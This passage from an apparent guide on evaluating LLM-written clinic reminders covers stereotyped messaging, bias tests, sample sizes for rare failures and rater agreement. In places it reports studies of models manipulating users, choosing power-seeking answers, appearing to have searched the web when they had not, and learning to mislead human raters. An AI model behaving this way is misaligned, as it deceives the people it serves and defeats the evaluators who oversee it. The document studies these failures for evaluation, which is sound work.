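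All 13 models followed the stereotype, writing more affectionately, politely and emotionally to women, and more directly to men, with more emphasis on logic and getting things done. Llama 3.3 encouraged a sister to learn a language with the prospect of "quality time together", and a brother with the idea that a new language could be "a game-changer" for their careers. GPT-5 showed a larger gap than the older GPT-4.1 in these messages, so the clinic can't assume that a newer model will be less biased.

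With 19 features tested at the usual threshold, about one per model would look significant by chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why the differences run in the same direction in model after model. Human readers saw the same pattern in Llama's messages, and GPT-4o's verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones. The study didn't measure which style persuades better or whether either does harm.

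Models' refusals offer little protection against stereotyped text. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 often refused to write political arguments aimed at a male or female audience, but all three wrote the personal messages without refusing, and those messages showed the stereotyped differences.

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examined 1,320 campaign-like messages about energy and climate, written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for men and women in four age groups. One measure compared the number of certainty words (C), such as "will" and "must", with the number of hedges (H), such as "might" and "could". The score, (C − H)/(C + H), runs from −1 for only hedges to 1 for only certainty words. All three models wrote with more certainty to men, with GPT-4o averaging −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women.

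A broader index, which also counted commands and verbs that suggest control, was significantly higher for messages to men in two of the three models. The index is a crude guide to how forceful a message sounds. It treats "can" as a hedge, so a message that told women "let's lead the charge!" and then "we can power progress" got one of the lowest scores. The clinic can use word counts to decide where to look for bias, but someone then has to read the messages.

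The evidence on age is weaker. In a smaller part of Islam's study, words of warmth such as "kind" and "caring" were much more typical of messages to people over 65, with odds about six times as high as for other ages in GPT-4o and Llama. But each model wrote only four messages to that age group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, found blunt examples of bias in marketing copy when they had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product. One for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", while one for women began "Savings made beautiful." The study's percentages are not reliable. The figure for women is four times the figure for men in all four word categories, and the proportions between age groups are also identical throughout, which would hardly ever happen with real word counts.

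Models can vary what they offer people, as well as the tone they use. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that Llama tended to suggest "high-end options" to people of high social status and "budget-friendly" ones to people of low status. It also found that models infer who someone is from stereotyped cues, so an operator can leave ethnicity or income out of a prompt and still get messages that depend on the model's guess about either.

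Personality has a similar effect. In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to persuade people with different personalities. Arguments for people described as highly neurotic contained more words about anxiety. This exploits a weakness, so it is a manipulative tactic as well as a difference between groups.

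### Useful tailoring and unjustified difference

Unbiased text can still treat people differently. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes how a party can tell families about family aid and students about student benefits, which gives each group information it can use. Goel and colleagues accept that discrimination can contribute to distress, and that acknowledging it in a reply may make someone feel understood. A campaigner could also argue that people respond better to a familiar style.

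The objection to personalisation is that a model usually knows only the person's group. Many women may care about family time, but that doesn't show that a particular woman does, or that her brother doesn't. Pauli and colleagues accept that personalisation can be desirable but worry that stereotyped messages will reinforce traditional gender roles. Goel and colleagues recommend asking people how they understand their own situation, which a one-off reminder can't do.

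The dispute matters less for the clinic because tailoring added less than half a point of persuasion in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The clinic therefore probably loses little by leaving out guesses about what men, women or immigrants want to hear. It can allow the text to differ between patients when it can identify a fact about the patient that is relevant to the vaccination or the booking.

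| Difference between messages | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only older patients read about their higher risk of needing hospital care. | Justified | The fact sheet links the risk to age. |
| Only patients with no previous flu jab read what to expect. | Justified | The record shows who is new to it. |
| Women read about protecting the family, men about missing work. | Unjustified | The record says nothing about family or work. |
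| Among patients over 65, those with certain names are more likely to read that the jab is free. | Unjustified | It is free for all of them. |

The clinic should write this list before it looks at any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to find a reason for whatever difference turns up.

### A matched-prompt test

A rater who reads one message at a time can't find the last two faults in the table. "Don't worry, it won't cost you anything" is true, friendly and useful. It is evidence of bias only if the model produces it far more often for one group than for another. A single matched pair isn't enough to show this, because the model's output varies between runs of the same prompt. The clinic has to compare how often the message appears in two sets of outputs whose prompts differ only in the recipient's group.

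Suppose it wants to know whether its prompt treats patients with South Asian names differently from those with English names.

1. **Copy the records.** The clinic takes 200 realistic patient records and makes two versions of each, identical except for the first name. It uses many names for each group, matched for sex and typical age, since a single name may carry associations of its own.
2. **Choose what to count.** Staff have noticed a few messages that reassure patients about money or embarrassment, so the clinic decides to count any mention of cost or shame.
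3. **Generate the messages.** The model writes one message from each version, with the same prompt and settings as in real use.
4. **Hide the group.** Someone replaces the names with a blank and shuffles all 400 messages, so that raters don't know which group each message was for.
5. **Compare the rates.** The clinic restores the labels and counts.

In this invented example, 18 of the 200 messages to patients with South Asian names mention shame or cost, compared with 6 of the 200 to patients with English names. The rates are 9% and 3%. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the clinic first combines the groups, which gives an overall rate of 24/400, or 6%. It then divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

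z = (0.09 − 0.03) / √(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.5

A z of 2.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. If the prompt really treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about 1% of such tests. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 percentage points.

The formula treats the two sets of messages as unrelated, although each record appears in both. McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the records where one version mentions shame or cost and the other doesn't. If three records mentioned either in both versions, 15 would do so only with the South Asian name and three only with the English name. z would then be (15 − 3)/√(15 + 3), or about 2.8, which is slightly stronger evidence.

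The raters should also read the 24 messages. A mention of cost might be harmless reassurance, but "There's no shame in asking for help with the form" implies that the patient can't fill it in. Counting both kinds of message together helps detect a pattern, but they may need different remedies.

### Testing many groups and features

The result is weaker evidence of bias if the clinic found it by searching through many comparisons. Suppose it compared five pairs of groups on eight features, such as length, warmth, urgency and mentions of cost, for a total of 40 tests. If the prompt had no bias, we would expect about two tests to give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the chance of at least one p-value as low as the clinic's would be about 37%.

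The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.00125, so the clinic's 0.01 would not be significant. Goel and colleagues used a less strict version called Holm's method for their 36 comparisons of marginalised and majority identities. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, then relaxes the threshold step by step for each larger one.

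Corrections make the threshold stricter, so the clinic would miss more real differences. It could instead choose two or three comparisons in advance, based on who its patients are and which differences would matter most. It would treat any other difference it notices as tentative until it has generated 400 new messages and tested that difference again. A second gap of 9% to 3% would be convincing because the clinic had predicted it.

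If the gap is real, the clinic could tell the model not to make assumptions about patients, and then repeat the test. A surer remedy is to stop giving the model the patient's name. The model can write "Hello [NAME]" and the clinic's software can fill in the name afterwards, so the name can't influence the rest of the text. The prompt still has to include the patient's age because the medical advice depends on it, so the clinic still needs to compare messages across age groups and check every difference against its list.

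## How many outputs to rate

The clinic's sample of 200 messages contained no bad ones. This is good evidence that its prompt doesn't fail often, but there could still be thousands of bad messages among the 200,000 that patients receive.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose each output has the same chance p of breaking the rubric. One output passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

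(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 200 this gives a limit of 1.5%, or about 3,000 bad messages among the 200,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for samples of 30 or more. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Outputs rated, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Bad messages this allows among 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
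| 200 | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

To rule out more than ten bad messages, the clinic would need about 60,000 clean ratings, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute each. In general, an operator who sends N messages and can tolerate B bad ones needs about 3N/B clean ratings, so it has to decide on B first. The clinic might accept 600 messages that leave out the phone number, but not 600 that wrongly tell patients the vaccine is safe for them.

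Doctors have long had the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons that reporting a series of operations without a death doesn't mean the risk of death is zero. It recommends a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a colleague, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

The 1.5% figure is an upper limit, not the most likely failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. If the clinic hired enough staff to handle 3,000 complaints, it would probably hire too many. A sample with no failures doesn't give a firm best estimate either. Two standard formulas that assume little in advance, (0 + ½)/(200 + 1) and (0 + 1)/(200 + 2), give 0.25% and 0.5%, or about 500 and 1,000 bad messages. The clinic can get a firmer estimate only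 with outside information, such as the failure rate of a similar prompt last year.

If the raters find one failure in 200, the upper limit rises to about 2.4%, and with two failures it rises to 3.1%. A team that discards the one bad message and reports a clean sample of 199 therefore understates the risk.

### Common failures and rare ones

Small batches usually reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Under DeepMind's goal-only prompt, 8.8% of replies contained manipulative cues. At that rate, only about 6% of 30-reply batches would contain no failures. If the failure rate is 0.1%, 82% of 200-reply batches would contain none.

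Raters need 33 outputs at the higher rate and 2,995 at the lower one to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also gives the figure 2,995 for showing that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than one human document in 1,000.

The clinic should therefore use batches of about 30 while drafting the prompt and save most of its raters' time for the final version. It shouldn't use the small batches to rank prompts that perform similarly, and the GPT-3 vaccination messages of Karinshak and colleagues show why. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

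| Prompt design | Usable without edits | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 4 of 30 | 13% | 4% to 31% |
| Bare instruction, adapted model | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

A higher share of the adapted model's messages were usable (20% against 13%), but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the two designs were equally good and six of the 40 messages were usable, at least two of the six would come from the adapted model's ten about 47% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would have required about 490 messages from each design.

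The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work well with numbers like these. For 2 of 10 it gives −5% to 45%, and for 0 of 200 it gives 0% to 0%, as if the clinic had proved that its prompt never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the formula relies on an approximation that fails in small samples and near 0% or 100%. It considers alternatives such as the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which most statistical software can calculate. The table uses Clopper-Pearson.

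### Revising until a batch is clean

The screening loop makes a clean sample less informative, because the operator keeps revising the prompt until it gets one. Suppose the clinic tries ten prompts, each of which fails 1% of the time, and rates 100 outputs from each. Each batch has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being clean. The chance that at least one of the ten is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰, or about 99%. The clinic would adopt the prompt that produced the clean batch, believing that its revisions had worked, although all ten prompts were equally bad.

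Selecting a prompt from several candidates because it passed also makes the upper limit on its failure rate less reliable. For a single prompt chosen in advance, 100 clean outputs support the claim that the failure rate is below 3%, because a prompt with a 3% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean outputs. If ten prompts with that failure rate are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 39%.

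*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that picking the prompt with the best score tends to favour prompts that were lucky in the sample, so their scores overstate how good they are. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect with models that revised their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. They then scored the final instructions on 600 questions not used in the selection. With a test set of 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test set than on the unused questions.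 With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

An operator improving a prompt that already works can be misled in the same way. When Hu and Tang gave a newer model a competent instruction to improve, the loops with 16 questions measured gains of 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank queries. On the unused questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for question types and didn't change for bank queries. These tasks have right answers that software can check, so the sizes of the errors don't apply to flu reminders, but the clinic would select prompts in the same way.

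The remedy is to stop revising the prompt, draw a fresh sample from the final version and base the upper limit on that sample alone. In the experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, because a fresh sample can also be too small.

If the fresh sample contains too many failures, the clinic has to revise the prompt and draw another sample, and the same problem can recur. To allow for this, the clinic can set a maximum number of final tests and divide the 5% between them, as in the Bonferroni correction. With two tests, the limit for a sample with no failures is about 3.7/n, or 1.8% for 200 outputs. With ten tests, it is about 5.3/n, or 2.6%.

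The clinic should also fix the size of the final sample before rating starts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that the simple formula doesn't apply if the results influence when raters stop. Even if a prompt fails 2% of the time, a team that keeps rating until it gets 200 clean outputs in a row will get them after about 2,800 ratings on average.

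### When raters miss failures

So far the calculations have assumed that raters catch every failure. If they catch only a share s, an output fails and gets flagged with probability ps, and the limit after a clean sample becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If raters catch half of the failures, 200 approved messages are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, or 6,000 bad messages. If they catch a fifth, the limit rises to 7.5%, or 15,000. An automated judge caught roughly a fifth of failure patterns in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The study also explains that a judge's report of no failures doesn't limit how high the true rate could be unless independent human ratings show how much the judge misses.

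The clinic can estimate s by mixing some known failures into the batch without telling the raters which they are. If the raters catch 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. With s at the lower end of that interval, the limit for 200 clean outputs is about 2.7%. The planted messages need to resemble the failures the clinic is worried about, since a rater who spots every wrong date may still miss most appeals to guilt.

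Raters also flag good messages by mistake. When they flag a share f of all messages, including a share a of the good ones, the estimated failure rate is

p = (f − a)/(s − a)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects an observed failure rate for the raters' known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to automated judges. Suppose the clinic's raters flag 12 of 200 messages, or 6%. If they are known to catch half of the failures and to wrongly flag 1% of good messages, the estimated failure rate is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 10%, well above the 6% they flagged.

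### When the sample differs from what gets sent

An upper limit applies only to messages produced in the same way as the sample. If the raters' 200 messages include ten for patients under 30, the overall limit is still 1.5%, but the limit for those patients is 26%. To get a limit of 1.5% for each of five age groups, the clinic needs 200 clean messages for each group.

A clinic can sensibly rate extra messages for a group that seems risky, but it then has to weight the results by each group's share of its patients. Suppose it finds five failures in 100 messages to younger patients and one in 100 to older patients. If only 20% of its patients are in the younger group, the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%, compared with 3% if the results are unweighted.

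Small differences in the input can greatly change how often a model produces harmful text. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model paraphrase harmful requests 25 times each and estimated how often other models would comply. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Flu reminders are much less provocative, but the result is a good reason to test with realistic patient records instead of a few tidy invented ones.

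Even very realistic inputs don't give exact predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict how often they would occur after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000 and later measured 63.4. Their worst prediction, of how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something, was off by a factor of 21.

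Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live service. The clinic should therefore produce its sample with the same software that will write the real messages.

**Clustered samples.** The formula also requires independent outputs. If the clinic runs its prompt ten times for each of 20 patients, it gets 200 messages, but a record that makes one message fail may make all ten fail. In the extreme case, where the record alone determines whether a message fails, the clinic has only 20 independent observations and its upper limit is 14%. Rating one message for each of 200 patients is a much better use of the same effort. The 30 GPT-3 messages were also clustered, because they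 came from ten instructions run three times each, so the interval of 4% to 31% is probably too narrow.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors corrected for clusters can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations. Using a ninth as many independent outputs would also triple the standard error.

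A provider can change a model without changing its name or the address that customers' software uses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such addresses every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Few outsiders can confirm what changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an undisclosed change weakens the link between a published test and the system people use. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that operators run their own checks before adopting an update. If the clinic learns of a change after screening, it needs a new sample, because its 200 ratings describe the old model.

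The clinic can avoid several of these problems because its messages are one-off. It can generate all 200,000 first, store them, and rate a random sample. The mix of patients in the sample will then be right apart from chance, and later changes to the model won't matter. Ruling out more than ten bad messages would take about 48,000 clean ratings instead of 60,000, because each message that someone reads is one fewer left unread. A chatbot operator can't do this, since the conversations haven't happened yet.

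### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that a sample of any practical size will probably miss them. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 real conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release, and could be confident of detecting only those that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

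In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it leads to a bad output. A single output shows only whether the model failed that time, so an input with a 0.1% chance of producing a bad output can look safe when run once.

They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of inputs increases. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of inputs. Extending the line gives the expected worst case for a larger number of inputs.

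Suppose the clinic finds that about one patient record in 100 has a failure chance of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 0.5%. If p is the failure chance, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 5.3, or by about 23%, when the number of records rises tenfold. If it keeps falling at this rate, it will be 4.1 at 10,000 records and 3.1 at 100,000, which correspond to failure chances of 1.7% and 4.4%. The clinic would then expect the worst of 100,000 records to produce a bad message about once in 23 attempts, although it had tested only 1,000.

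Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also tested about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, forecasting the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 5 percentage points, but this test used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from persuasive messages.

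The method reduces the number of inputs, but each one must be run many times. To measure a 0.1% chance of failure, the clinic would need thousands of outputs for a single patient record, too many for people to rate. For most of their tests, the researchers avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. That doesn't work well for guilt-tripping, which a model can word in many different ways.

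Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed through importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each bad output by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered version. If the altered version is 100 times as likely to produce a certain insult, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition and could estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

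Rating one reply per request can miss harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Other methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of inputs lead to a fairly bad output, 10% of those to a worse one, and 10% of those to a failure, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At each stage, the software searches near the worst inputs found so far, so it tests fewer safe ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models write far too much or repeat themselves, with as few as 200 evaluations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar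 and Liu, 2026) applies it to the internal activity of very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

These methods depend on different assumptions.

| Source | What the method needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The failure chance of each test input | Real inputs come from the same population as the test inputs, and the worst cases follow the fitted line |
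| Angell and colleagues | Access to the model's weights, and an accurate judge | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original |
| Eshra and colleagues | Only the model's outputs, and a score for how bad each one is | The artificial prompts are a useful standard for comparing models; the results don't estimate rates in real use |
| Parulekar and Liu | Access to the model's internal activity, and a failure that consists of one particular token | A fitted statistical description of that activity is accurate |

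A clinic that rents its model can't use methods that need access to the model's internals. It could try Jones and colleagues' method, with an automated judge to score the repeated runs, but the forecast wouldn't include any failures the judge missed. The forecast would be most useful for finding the patient records with the highest chances of failure, so that staff could read those patients' messages before the clinic sent them.

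## What human raters agree on and what they miss

All the sample-size calculations depend on raters recognising a bad message when they read one. If raters miss failures, a sample with no flagged messages is less reassuring. The clinic can check whether a rater judged a date correctly by looking it up. Guilt-tripping can't be checked this way, so researchers usually measure whether raters agree with each other.

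### Agreement and chance

Suppose two of the clinic's raters read the same 100 messages. Each flags 10 as manipulative, including five that both flag.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A passes** | 5 | 85 |

The raters agree on 90 messages out of 100. That sounds high, but they would agree on most messages even if they flagged them at random, because both pass nearly everything. Two people who each flag a random 10% will both flag about 1% of the messages and both pass about 81%, so they agree on 82% by chance. Kappa measures how far the raters got beyond this:

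κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each rater had flagged half of the messages and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

The raw percentage of agreement means less as failures become rarer. Two raters who each flag two messages out of 200, but choose different ones, agree 98% of the time with a kappa slightly below zero. Counting the flags also helps. In the first example, the two raters flagged 15 messages between them and agreed on only five of them.

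With 100 messages, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the 20 messages in the clinic's trial round are far too few for a useful estimate. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right, since two raters who overlook the same fake deadlines are counted as agreeing about them.

Studies with more than two raters often use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, the latter of which can be used when ratings are missing or the scale is ordered. Both equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance.

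### How well raters agree about manipulation

For *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025), five students read 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor* and decided whether each contained manipulation and of what kind. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.429, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. If that figure describes the yes-or-no question, and the students said yes about half the time, two students agreed on average on about 71% of the conversations.

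The clinic should probably expect less, because half of the conversations were manipulative and they came from a contest in which people scheme against each other. The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

Raters agreed much less in a study of a model's answers to everyday questions. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, had a small model answer 130 questions, first plainly and then with instructions to manipulate. They produced a third answer to each question by adjusting the model's internal calculations towards honesty. For each question, three raters recruited online picked the most and least manipulative answers.

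The raters ranked the instructed answer as more manipulative than the plain one 72% of the time. If two raters each did this 72% of the time regardless of the question, they would agree in about 60% of cases (0.72² + 0.28²). The raters actually agreed in 59%. So one rater's view of a particular pair of answers did not help predict another's, although the raters as a group clearly found the instructed answers more manipulative.

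A majority vote can hide disagreement among raters. Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of their 13 tactics, partly because the plain answers sometimes used them too. For the other nine, the majority of raters picked the answer written with instructions to use the tactic as more manipulative in 92% of cases. But individual raters picked it only 77% of the time, and three raters with an independent 77% chance on every question would produce a majority for that answer about 87% of the time. The researchers therefore rely on the overall direction of the ratings, not on the result for any one answer.

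The clinic can do the same when it compares two prompts. If raters flag 12% of one prompt's messages for guilt and 3% of another's, in samples of several hundred, the second prompt is probably better, even if the raters disagree about which messages to flag. But raters can't be trusted to screen individual messages.

One of the four dropped tactics was distorting risks, which is a particular worry in health messages. The distortions the model was told to write may have been too subtle for raters to notice, or the plain answers may already have distorted risks.

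Experts and laypeople don't necessarily agree on what counts as manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues validated the LLM judge for their manipulation experiments, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, along with labels from their own team and from university professors who study manipulation and influence. For a small number of difficult cases, they compared the professors' labels with those of laypeople, who had written definitions and examples to work from. Agreement was about what chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.046). Agreement between the professors and the LLM judge was higher but still poor, at 0.15.

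An earlier version of the judge had flagged all of these cases, so the set contained no obviously innocent replies, and agreement on ordinary messages should be higher. The researchers take the result as a sign that the judge applied a more consistent standard of manipulation than the laypeople did. This evidence is weak because they don't report how well the professors agreed with one another. If the professors also disagreed, the definitions may be the problem.

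### How raters' beliefs affect what offends them

Whether a message seems offensive depends partly on who reads it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. People who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while those who thought hate speech was more harmful tended to find them more offensive (0.45).

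Raters' race made less difference than their beliefs. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. More conservative raters were also more likely to see posts in African American English as toxic. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of anti-Black posts. So the clinic can't assume that a panel is balanced because its mix of ages and ethnic groups is right. A rater of any age who thinks old people are helpless may see nothing wrong with "Even at 78 you can manage a phone call".

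People outside the group that a text targets can underestimate or overestimate the offence, depending on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared their toxicity ratings with those of people in the group. Outsiders gave lower ratings to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Outsiders may therefore miss some insults and also flag text that the people concerned don't mind.

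An operator can find such patterns only if it knows who gave each rating. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, lists several collections of ratings that include this information. One on the safety of chatbots records each rater's gender, age, ethnicity and education, and one on toxicity adds religion, politics and whether the rater has experienced toxic behaviour. The clinic would probably need only each rater's age group, first language and whether they are a patient or a member of staff.

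### When to keep a disagreement

Two raters who disagree about whether Margaret's last flu jab was in 2023 or 2024 can check the record to see which of them is wrong. A disagreement about whether "Please don't leave it too late" is false urgency may simply mean that the rubric is unclear, and a ruling during the trial round may settle it.

Raters sometimes understand a question in the same way and still react differently. Suppose a clinic asks five people to rate a message for its older patients that begins "We know technology can be confusing". The three raters in their thirties find it kind, and the two in their seventies find it patronising. A majority vote would approve the message and discard the opinions of the only raters close to the patients' age. The clinic should keep every individual rating and look at how the raters split before deciding what to do.

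A majority vote also works badly when raters miss most failures. Suppose each of three raters catches 40% of the manipulative messages, independently of the others, and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

| Rule for failing a message | Bad messages caught | Good messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone flags it | 40% | 2% |
| At least two of three flag it | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least one of three flags it | 78% | 6% |

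A majority vote catches fewer bad messages than a single rater would. Letting any one rater flag a message catches about twice as many, but also flags about 12 good messages in a sample of 200. In practice the gain will be smaller, since raters tend to miss the same subtle cases. Still, rereading 12 short messages takes little time, so the clinic should use the "any one rater" rule for faults that could hurt someone.

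### Why impressions don't predict effects

Raters are often asked whether a message is persuasive, but their answers poorly predict whether it will persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested this with 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues. They first measured the messages' effects in a survey of 23,167 people, only some of whom saw messages. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict which messages had worked best.

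Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Experience and knowledge of the issue didn't help, although 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the real effects. But all the groups expected the messages to work better than they did.

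Asking recipients for their own reaction isn't much more reliable. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several COVID-19 messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on new participants. All four increased people's intention to follow public health advice compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One message seemed to beat it in an earlier study but had no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test two weeks later.

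Even people's own sense of being influenced can be misleading. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that highly confident answers from a model made people feel more influenced and moved their opinions further, but didn't make them significantly more likely to change sides.

The less effective message can get higher ratings even if people who rate a message highly are also more likely to act on it. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are keen on vaccines and half are reluctant, and the clinic tests two messages on large groups of both.

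| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Keen patients | Rating 4.8, 60% book | Rating 4.4, 64% book |
| Reluctant patients | Rating 3.2, 20% book | Rating 2.8, 24% book |
| All patients | Rating 4.0, 40% book | Rating 3.6, 44% book |

For each message, patients who rate it higher book more often, because keen patients like everything the clinic sends. But the message with the lower average rating gets more bookings. The link between ratings and bookings comes from differences between patients, so the clinic can't use it to choose between messages.

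The clinic's 1-to-5 persuasiveness score can still show that patients find a message confusing or off-putting, but the clinic shouldn't use it to choose between two prompts with similar scores. To find out which works better, the clinic would have to send approved messages from each to randomly chosen patients and count the bookings. It would need about 2,400 patients per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between booking rates of 40% and 44%.

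The same problem affects judgements about manipulation. A rater who thinks "nobody would fall for that" is making the kind of prediction that professionals get wrong. The rubric should have raters judge whether the message uses guilt, not whether the guilt would work.

### Fluent text and wrong answers

A well-written message can also persuade the rater. The best-known test of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of training based on people's rankings. The models answered questions about a long story and wrote computer programs.

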